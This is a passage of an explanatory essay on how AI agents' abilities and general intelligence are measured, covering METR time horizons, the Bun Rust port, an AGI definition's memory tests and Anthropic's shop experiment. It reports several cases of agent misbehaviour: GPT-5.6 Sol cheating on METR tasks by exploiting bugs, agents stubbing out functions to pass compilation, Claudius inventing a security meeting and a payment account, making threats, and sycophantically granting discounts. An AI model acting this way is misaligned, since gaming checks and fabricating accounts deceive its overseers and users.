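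GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was also hard to measure because the result depended on how METR (2026) scored its attempts to cheat. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids as cheating. Scoring those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400), and accepting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR, which needed OpenAI's approval for its post, doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

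In November 2026, METR released a new set of evaluations with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

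### From half an hour to a century

Grady and Huang estimated in January 2026 that agents could work "reliably" for about 30 minutes. They assumed this time would double about every seven months, as METR had found for 2019 to 2025, and predicted that agents would reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The dates roughly fit that rate, since going from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, and reaching a 2,000-hour working year takes about eight more.

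The doubling time matters a great deal over so many steps. METR's January update gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from the same half hour, the three rates lead to very different dates:

| Doubling time | A working day | A working year | A working century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2028 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 131 days | 2027 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 89 days | end of 2026 | end of 2028 | 2030 |

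The essay's starting point is close to the 27 minutes that METR had measured for Opus 4.5 at 80% success, so "reliably" in the essay seems to mean about 80% of the time. At 50% success, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within weeks of the essay, although the low end of its interval was five hours. The forecast for 2028 was therefore too cautious at 50% success, but it may be about right at 80%.

AI may be improving more slowly at work inside companies. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them.

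No one could time a person on a task that takes a century. METR also counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. Grady and Huang's examples of a century's work include cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials and mining every customer support ticket ever filed. A company could divide much of that work among many short-lived agents today. Their other example, rewriting the whole US tax code to make it coherent, fits METR's idea of a long task much better.

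### Why coding may be a special case

METR's main results come almost entirely from software and related technical work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of software tasks doesn't measure general intelligence, and that a model with a 16-hour horizon might still be unable to sensibly discuss the plot of a new two-hour film. METR largely agrees about the limits of its chart. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

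Grady and Huang could answer that nothing in the loop is specific to code, since their recruiting agent searched, compared and changed course much as a coding agent does. But the loop helps an agent far less in some fields than in others, depending on the feedback after each step. In the invoice example, the agent reran the tests, which showed within seconds whether its edit had worked, whereas a recruiter may need a year to find out whether a hire was a good one.

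Automatic checking helps coding agents both in training and in use. In training, reinforcement learning can reward a model for correct answers in coding and mathematics because a program can recognise them. When an agent is working, each failed test shows it a specific problem to fix. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents can build with this kind of feedback. They gave agents written specifications for 22 pieces of software that they estimated would each take an experienced developer weeks or months. The agents had to use MoonBit, a programming language so new that models have seen little of it in training. The agents could run a tenth of the tests and submit repeatedly until the hidden ones passed. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 19 of the 22, probably with little help from remembered code.

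But even there, success fell sharply on the hardest tasks, so a good checker isn't enough. METR found the same in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where training time shows whether an idea worked. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that humans spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and GPT-5 made no real progress. An agent can also try to satisfy the checker without doing the task properly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tasks.

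### Porting Bun

The most striking demonstration in support of Grady and Huang's claim came in May 2026, when Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Programmers must release memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes had caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust prevents many such mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, reports that the agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

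Sumner began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the discussion became a written guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. At least two other agents, working in separate context windows, reviewed each agent's code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. The first full translation didn't work at all. Agents then fixed about 16,000 Rust compiler errors, followed by the failures in Bun's own tests. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. Sumner merged the result when every test passed on all six platforms, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

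The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and he reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

Bun's tests made much of this possible. They are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could check the Rust version as they had checked the Zig one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this a crucial enabling factor. The old program also defined almost everything the new one should do.

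Sumner used a good deal of his own judgment. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the original structure. When agents working in the same folder began to undo one another's changes, he had the instructions rewritten. When he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. The tests missed 19 faults that the port had introduced, which users and developers later found and which have all since been fixed. In one, a line that updated a list was inside a check that Rust removes from finished versions of a program, so the program skipped the update without warning.

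### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that no program could grade. The agents tackled the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the kind it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

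The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although Kirgis's team had to patch one bug in the harness. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both of the agents' finished papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

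The agents had given up on good ideas too early. The one working on personas planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting unusual data, mostly on artificial examples, and when they failed, wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents had consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same weaknesses. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent made similar mistakes, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

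Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But they have published the reviews so that others can judge, and the agents' papers had objective faults, including exceeding the conference's page limit.

The two cases also differ in ways other than how easily someone could check the work. Sumner had a newer model, about 55 times as much money for model calls, and his own close attention for most of the 11 days. A better comparison is between two parts of the research experiment, where the same agent with the same budget succeeded at the engineering but failed at deciding what to do with the results. The new METR evaluations are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of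 AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents may still greatly speed up research while people make these decisions. METR investigated Anthropic in November 2026 and concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and that Anthropic had parts of the analysis redacted. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended skills they tested may not be those that limit progress.

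Those skills are central to Grady and Huang's claim, though. They describe figuring things out as forming hypotheses, testing them, hitting dead ends and changing course until something works. The agents in the research experiment formed sensible hypotheses, tested them and hit dead ends, but didn't change course. Grady and Huang could count that as one of the failures they had already conceded, because their definition sets no required success rate.

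## A ten-part test of human abilities, and whether saved notes count as memory

Grady and Huang's definition has no pass mark, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets one of 100%. It requires a machine to match or exceed the mental range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by tasks adapted from psychologists' tests of people. Its 33 authors include the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, who had called earlier announcements of AGI premature. The definition leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

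### The ten abilities and their scores

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For more than a century, researchers have given people large collections of mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. People who remember word lists well, for example, tend to do well on other tests of the same kind of memory. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with general intelligence at the top. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it.

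Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten headings from the broad abilities and gave each of them 10% of the total.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
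| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech recorded in a noisy pub | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
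| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4's total is 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27, and GPT-5's is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, which some later work still uses. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, the kind of profile that Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged".

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so its newest score is for a model that predates the agents Grady and Huang had in mind. Anyone may grade a newer model. The definition specifies tasks rather than fixed questions, and graders choose the best tests available at the time. This flexibility makes it harder for a company to inflate a score by training on the questions, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

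Full marks also require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. One test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person picks the shape that completes a pattern. A system gets full marks only at or above the 90th percentile of a human population, so about nine people in ten would fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. A machine could therefore match most graduates and still score below the 100% pass mark.

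*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, rates this one highly for stating exactly whom a machine must match, but criticises it for leaving open whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could in principle score 100% by responding to testers' prompts, without ever starting a task on its own.

### Why GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories

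To test memory storage, a tester shows the system something new, then gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. The tester then asks about the new material in a separate session, with external tools off. The material might be a phone number, the plot of a 3,000-word story, a cipher with an invented name, or several fictional people. Linking such items is worth 4 points, remembering the gist of stories and events is worth 3, and recalling things word for word is worth 3.

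One item, personalization adherence, is worth one point. A user states a preference, such as always putting a comma before the final "and" in a list, and a week later the system has to follow it without a reminder. The Berlin invoicing agent did something very similar when it opened its note and used the Berlin date from the start.

Whether that agent would earn the point depends on how the tester applies the ban on external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of a tool and don't mention memory folders. But an agent reads its folder through tool calls, so a strict tester would turn the folder off and the agent would score zero. If a lenient tester left it on, the agent could pass most of the text items. It might do worse with faces and voices, unless it could save the pictures and recordings.

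GPT-5 would fall short of AGI on this test even if saved notes counted as memory. Full credit for memory storage would raise its total from 57% to 67%. If testers also allowed web search, it might gain the 4 points it lost for stating false things as fact, for a total of 71%. But if a later model closed all the other gaps, whether it passed would depend only on whether testers allowed tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues are strict because they think developers use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses, with workarounds they call "capability contortions". One is using a long context window in place of stored memories. An agent that can't remember a company's program from yesterday reads the whole program again today. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and eventually fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another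 is using a search tool in place of reliable recall. They say this hides two separate weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting store of its own experiences that it can update.

They worry that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They suggest instead a module that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in new experiences. One candidate is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the main ones.

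Their complaint about cost holds up well, since the harness sends the whole record with every call. Their claim about work that lasts days or weeks looks weaker than it did in 2025. The agents that translated Bun worked for 11 days across many context windows. But they could find nearly everything they needed in the old program and its tests, whereas a new employee in most jobs has to learn a lot that nobody has written down.

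### What a note can carry, and what practice changes

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wrote a widely read essay about this problem in June 2025. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his work, and found that they did not improve with use. A human editor starts out worse but learns from each correction.

Patel asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone the way people have to teach a model. A student tries to play once. When she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who has never held a saxophone either. No set of instructions would enable a later student to play well on the first attempt. Patel accepted that a written summary can carry experience between sessions in software engineering, where so much of the work is text, but he expected such summaries to be brittle elsewhere.

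Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that October that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lacked continual learning. He compared the context window to what a person has in mind during the day. During sleep, the brain seems to turn some of that into lasting changes, and Karpathy saw no equivalent stage in language models. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature copies part of this idea, but it reorganises the notes without changing the model's weights.

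Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic have argued that models may not need to learn on the job. They told Patel in May 2025 that companies could automate most white-collar work within about five years even if progress in algorithms stopped, because it would be worth collecting training data for each kind of job in advance. Patel replied that his editors had become good by noticing small problems peculiar to his show and adapting to them, not by doing a training exercise built for each part of their work. Training in advance could teach a model the general work of an editor without teaching it what a particular employer wants.

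Some of that local knowledge does fit in a file. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, a note changes the memory m, while practice changes the policy π that turns memory and observation into action. The invoice note could be just nine words long because the model's training already covered programming and time zones. Similarly, a written reminder to play a passage more lightly is useful only to someone who can already play the violin.

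The case of Henry Molaison shows that a person can gain skill from practice without remembering the practice. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could store almost no new facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes as he practiced over three days, although he never remembered having tried the task before. By contrast, an agent with a notes folder has a record of its earlier attempts, but those attempts have not made the model more skilled.

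Files can hold skills as well as reminders. Hu and colleagues distinguish factual memory from experiential memory, which builds up an agent's ability to solve problems as it completes tasks. Their survey includes designs that turn past work into reusable tools. An agent that has struggled to clean up a certain kind of spreadsheet can save a program that does it, then run that program the next time instead of working out the method again. This gives the agent a lasting new skill without changing the weights, as long as it can express the skill as code, which is harder for something like judging whether a joke will work on Patel's show.

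Changing the weights has its own problems. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated retraining can make a model unstable or cause it to lose older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Editing one stored fact also often leaves related ones unchanged. A model taught that a firm had moved from Berlin to Lisbon might still list German public holidays for the firm. Akinrele and colleagues conclude that agents' memory in 2026 remains largely external to the model. External systems have greatly improved what agents retain and retrieve, but they don't regard such memory as equivalent to an internal state that develops with experience.

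### Otto's notebook

The best argument for counting the folder as memory comes from philosophy. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too.

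Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because the entry in his notebook does for him what a stored memory does for her. The only difference, they say, is that the entry is outside his body. If something would count as part of a person's thinking inside the head, they see no good reason to exclude it because it is outside.

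Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting an outside object as part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook meets them, but not every library book does. A developer can check an agent's memory file against each condition.

**Constant use.** Otto always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it. An agent's folder is available in every session where the developer connects it, but whether the agent consults it depends on the harness. Without an instruction like the one Anthropic's service adds to the prompt, agents may read little of what they write.

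Khan and Lipizzi (2026) observed this directly in *Memory in the Loop*, where they gave four models of the GPT-5 class a six-turn task about a trip, with a context window too small to hold all of it. Agents that relied on the window alone recalled none of five facts at the end. Agents that could also write to and read from a store at any step averaged between 3.6 and 4.8, depending on the model. Every fact they missed was in the store. They saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once in each run, and that search returned at most eight. When Khan and Lipizzi added code that blocked duplicate entries, which had been crowding out useful ones, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.

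**Easy access.** Otto can find an entry without difficulty. An agent can open a short file in one tool call, but a large folder is harder because the agent has to guess which file matters, and reading everything would fill the context window. Khan and Lipizzi interpret easy access as speed. A store inside the agent's own program answered in about 0.1 milliseconds, while one across a network took about 100 milliseconds. In an experiment that limited the time an agent could spend on memory in each turn, slowing the store made agents repeat actions they had already taken, from none of 12 at in-program speed to an average of 7.2 with a delay of 110 milliseconds. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the fast store can work as an extension of working memory, and they class Otto's paper notebook as long-term memory.

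**Automatic trust.** Otto trusts his notebook as readily as Inga trusts her memory. Agents often do the same with their notes, so a false note would probably mislead the Berlin agent. But a model reads a note alongside the other text in its context, and may give another passage more weight. Khan and Lipizzi say their agents fail this condition because they read the store only once. That could equally be a failure of constant use, since the agents can't trust or distrust an entry they never retrieve.

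Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggested a condition of **past endorsement**, that Otto must also have consciously accepted the information at some point and that it is in the notebook because he did. Nobody knows whether "consciously" could apply to a language model. If the condition means only that the agent's own earlier work produced the entry, the invoice note meets it. Instructions that a user typed into the file don't, and notes that a scheduled process has rewritten are a borderline case.

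A carefully built agent could therefore meet the first three conditions about as well as Otto does. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole approach, arguing that working with a mind, however closely, can't make a tool part of it. Khan and Lipizzi answer that they claim only that a fast store can play the same functional role as the context window, which the field already calls working memory. This won't persuade readers who don't define mental states by their role.

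Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes a practical way to tell whether aids extend an ability the system already has or stand in for a missing one. An evaluator tests the system with all its aids, then with damaged ones, and then with none. If the score falls by less than 20 points at each step, and the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays roughly the same, the aids were extending an existing ability. If the score collapses, they were standing in for a missing one. In his invented examples, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% and then to 65%, while another's falls from 80% to 45% and then to 20%. Reynolds notes that people with notebooks and calculators would pass, because they can still function when these break, though less efficiently.

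Otto would fail this test, however, because he couldn't find the museum without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers take that same dependence as a reason to count the notebook as his memory. Molaison's memory also collapsed when he lost part of his brain, but nobody concluded that the hippocampus had only been masking a deficiency. Removing a part can show how much a system depends on it, but not whether the part belongs to the system.

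Whether saved notes should count as memory depends on what the test is for. A neurologist takes Otto's notebook away before testing his memory because she wants to know about his brain. Somebody deciding whether he can travel across New York alone should let him keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues, like the neurologist, want a diagnosis, in their case of what a model lacks, so they reasonably compare it with adults who take memory tests without notes. An employer choosing an agent needs to know what it can do with its notes, and should let it keep them.

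Even if the notebook counts as memory, the argument applies to only part of the dispute about continual learning. Clark and Chalmers used Otto to argue about beliefs, such as where a museum is. Continual learning also includes skills, and Otto couldn't learn to play the saxophone just by writing down everything his teacher told him.

### What a fixed model can compute with unlimited memory

Adding memory to a language model removes one theoretical limit. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans proved that an existing model, with its weights unchanged, can carry out any computation if given unlimited external memory.

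The proof begins with the model alone. Its prompt has a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can't do some simple jobs when the input can be arbitrarily long. For example, it can't always check whether the brackets in an expression match, because a long enough expression can have more open brackets to keep track of than the machine has states.

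In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that avoids this limit. It has a small, fixed table of rules and an endless tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other if the tape contains a description of it. One of the smallest known universal machines has 15 states and 2 symbols, so its table covers 30 combinations of state and symbol.

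Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a memory through a simple loop. The loop fetched a prompt from memory, gave it to the model, used pattern matching to pick out the instructions in the reply, and stored the results. Schuurmans wrote prompts that made the model's replies reproduce the rules of the 15-state machine. Because the table of rules is finite, he could check the cases one by one. The 15-state machine can imitate any other Turing machine, so by a standard argument, a system that imitates it can too.

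The result doesn't establish general intelligence, because somebody has to supply the program. The proof guarantees that for any computable task, some memory content would make the system perform it, but it gives no reason to think the model could find that content. The model also contributes little to the construction, since a printed list of 30 rules could replace all 540 billion weights. An ordinary laptop with as much memory as it needs is universal in the same sense, and most people don't consider it intelligent. A laptop needs programmers to tell it what to do, as did ENIAC, the computer to which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared chatbots. A general intelligence should be able to work out much of that for itself.

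The proof does count against one strong version of the sceptics' claim, that a model with fixed weights could never learn anything new after training. Learning methods are computations, so a fixed model with enough memory could in principle train a second network step by step and store that network's changing weights in its files. Experiments such as Khan and Lipizzi's are needed to find out whether agents in practice write notes that improve their work, and whether they use them.

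### Equal weights, human tests and the treatment of a zero

Giving each ability 10% means that remembering anything new counts for no more than speed. Reynolds objects that a slow system can still learn and reason, but a fast one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He would weight each ability partly by how strongly it correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly by how much other abilities depend on it. His example weights nevertheless give reasoning 14% and long-term storage only 7%, because he splits one broad human ability into storage and retrieval. They would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds calls the numbers illustrative, but they show that a defensible choice of weights can easily move a total by several points.

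Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. They chose equal ones because they didn't want to assume that the structure of human intelligence carries over to machines. In people, a good score for reasoning about unfamiliar patterns predicts good scores on many other mental tests, but this may not be true of an AI system.

This weakens the reason for using human tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, which most of the debate about AGI has ignored. They define it as a statistical factor that accounts for the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Those correlations let a psychologist learn a lot about a person from an hour of small puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from this research, but their total is an ordinary sum, which anyone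 could calculate for ten unrelated abilities. A model's score for recalling word lists may indicate very little about what else it can do.

Some items also seem to measure how human a system is. One point depends on the Stroop effect, the delay people show in naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The system's delay has to be under 90 milliseconds. Image generation is worth 3 points, although Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to draw a complicated mental image. They are comparing the machine with a person who has drawing tools, yet they don't let the machine use saved notes in the memory tests.

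The sum creates a further problem, since strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. A system with full marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say themselves that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would change the formula instead. The scores s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 100%, go into a generalised mean:

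Mₚ = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati used the older total for GPT-5:

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's combined score |
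|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The combined score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the scores of two versions of GPT-5, about 10% and 18%, on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the two tests measure different things, so their scores need not match.

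The 16% also depends partly on how the calculation handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one-millionth. Using one-billionth instead would have given about 8%.

The stricter formulas are very sensitive to small changes near zero. Suppose a tester let GPT-5 use a memory file, and the only extra item it passed was remembering a user's preference for a week, which it did by saving one note about commas. Its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%.

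## Agents left to run for weeks: a shop and a Pokémon game

An agent with a notes folder could pass the memory test of Hendrycks and colleagues by saving a phone number and looking it up two days later. Running a shop for a month is harder, because the agent has to find the right note at the right moment and act on it even when a customer asks for a discount. In 2025 Anthropic put a Claude agent in charge of a small shop, and an independent developer had Google's Gemini play a Pokémon video game from start to finish. Both agents had tools and persistent memory, and both kept some false ideas or bad habits for a long time.

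A failure of this kind can have three causes. The model may have had the right information and reasoned badly. The memory may have stored something false or failed to return something true. Or the harness may never have supplied a fact the model needed. The cause affects what we can infer about general intelligence, because engineers can often fix a harness quickly, but a model with poor judgment will probably show it in other harnesses too.

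### The first month of the shop

The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. Staff called the agent Claudius. It could search the web, change prices and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also email Andon Labs, an AI safety company that restocked the shop and secretly posed as the wholesalers. Because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in the context window, the agent had tools to save notes, such as the shop's cash balance, and read them later.

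Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, including a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, but it lost money. The steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, and Grady and Huang later suggested that a machine is AGI if you can hire it.

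Some of the mistakes had little to do with memory. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Another customer pointed out that the shop was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had it for free, and Claudius kept selling it. Claudius had the relevant facts in the conversation or could have found them with one web search, so the most likely explanation is bad reasoning.

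For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. The harness may be partly responsible. The part of the agent's instructions that Anthropic published doesn't include a payment account, so the model may have been filling a gap.

The cause of the discounts is the hardest to diagnose. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to stop issuing discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may never have saved the plan, may have saved it but not looked at it, or may have read it and given in to the next customer anyway. The notes from those days might show which explanation is right, but Anthropic describes only the behaviour. The company said learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, and also suspected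 that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

### A meeting that never happened

On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

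Claudius's notes then described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

The notes tool worked properly throughout, storing what the model wrote. The model made up the meeting and saved it in a note, which it could then read as fact in later calls. In this case the false note did little harm and may have helped to end the episode. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The harness may have contributed, because the instructions described email but the messages went through Slack.

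### What changed in the second phase

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports much better results. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and Claudius had opened branches in New York and London. It had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Engineers had given it a database of customers and orders, a web browser, and tools for setting reminders and creating payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The inventory system always displayed what each item had cost, so Claudius no longer had to look this up in its notes before setting a price.

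Anthropic also changed the prompt so that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and counts this among the most effective changes. Claudius could already search the web in the first phase, so its early quotes were bad partly because it hadn't looked up available information, and the new instruction made up for that.

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic replaced the model and improved the harness over the same period, and the employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

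The behavior of a second agent helps explain the discounts. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, even though it also told Claudius not to accept any price with a margin under 50%. Forgetting is a poor explanation for so many approvals, because Cash's job was to be strict and it had to decide on each request directly. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks both had learned in training to act like a friend who wants to be nice.

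The two agents also talked to each other at night, sometimes for hours, about "eternal transcendence". Engineers eventually stopped this with firmer prompts.

Procedures prevented only the mistakes someone had anticipated. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had the tools to look up the law, but the new checks covered only prices and delivery times.

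Customers who hadn't grown tired of the game were harder to deal with. Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. The agent running the shop started with $1,000 and had another agent as its chief executive. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs built a simulated vending machine business, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), before it worked on the real one. Each task was simple, so that the difficulty would come from the length of the run. Performance often got worse as the run went on.

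The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts one simulated year. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, each agent starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a run takes 60 to 100 million tokens. A web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, after which the harness trims the record. If that is right, the context holds only about a thousandth of a run at any moment, and the model depends on notes and reminders for the rest. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can fail, and customers demand refunds.

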